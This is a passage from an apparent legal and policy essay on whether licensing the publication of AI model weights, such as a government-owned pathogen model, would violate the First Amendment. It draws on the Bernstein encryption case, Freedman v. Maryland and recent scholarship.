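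Hosted access could reduce the risk and some of these drawbacks. For example, a scientist in Brazil without a large computer may get more use from an account on a hosted model than from weights she can't run.

### The free-speech objection

A licensing rule for weights might also violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In his October 2026 article, Vagle says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

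The main precedent supports the same conclusion but doesn't settle the matter. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, challenged the export licensing of encryption software. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing his source code. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before it could. An important part of Bernstein's argument was that programmers write source code partly for other people to read. Nobody reads model weights that way, so the argument is harder to apply to them.

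Barthold (2026) goes further in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the public has a right to receive what models produce and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. This argument fits a chatbot that discusses politics better than a network that returns stability scores for proteins, but it would still be a serious argument for a company or university that wanted to publish a scientific model as part of its research. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights.

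Vagle's advice is sensible because the protections would improve a licensing system even if courts decided that weights aren't speech. The Supreme Court set out the classic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a ban and carry the burden of proof. For weights, this would mean a published standard, a short deadline and a judge who could review a refusal. Judicial review is weak under current export law because the 2018 act exempts most licensing decisions from the usual route for challenging an agency.

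The First Amendment objection is weakest where the government owns the model. The amendment protects private speakers from the government and doesn't require the Energy Department to publish its own files. The department can keep a pathogen model private, host it or send it to one partner without restricting anyone else's speech.

The university co-author is in a different position. Suppose the professor has a copy of the weights and wants to post them, but the department objects. If the grant gave the department a say over release, the dispute is mainly about the terms the university accepted. The constitutional objection is strongest if the grant didn't, because the government would then have to stop a private scientist from publishing unclassified research.
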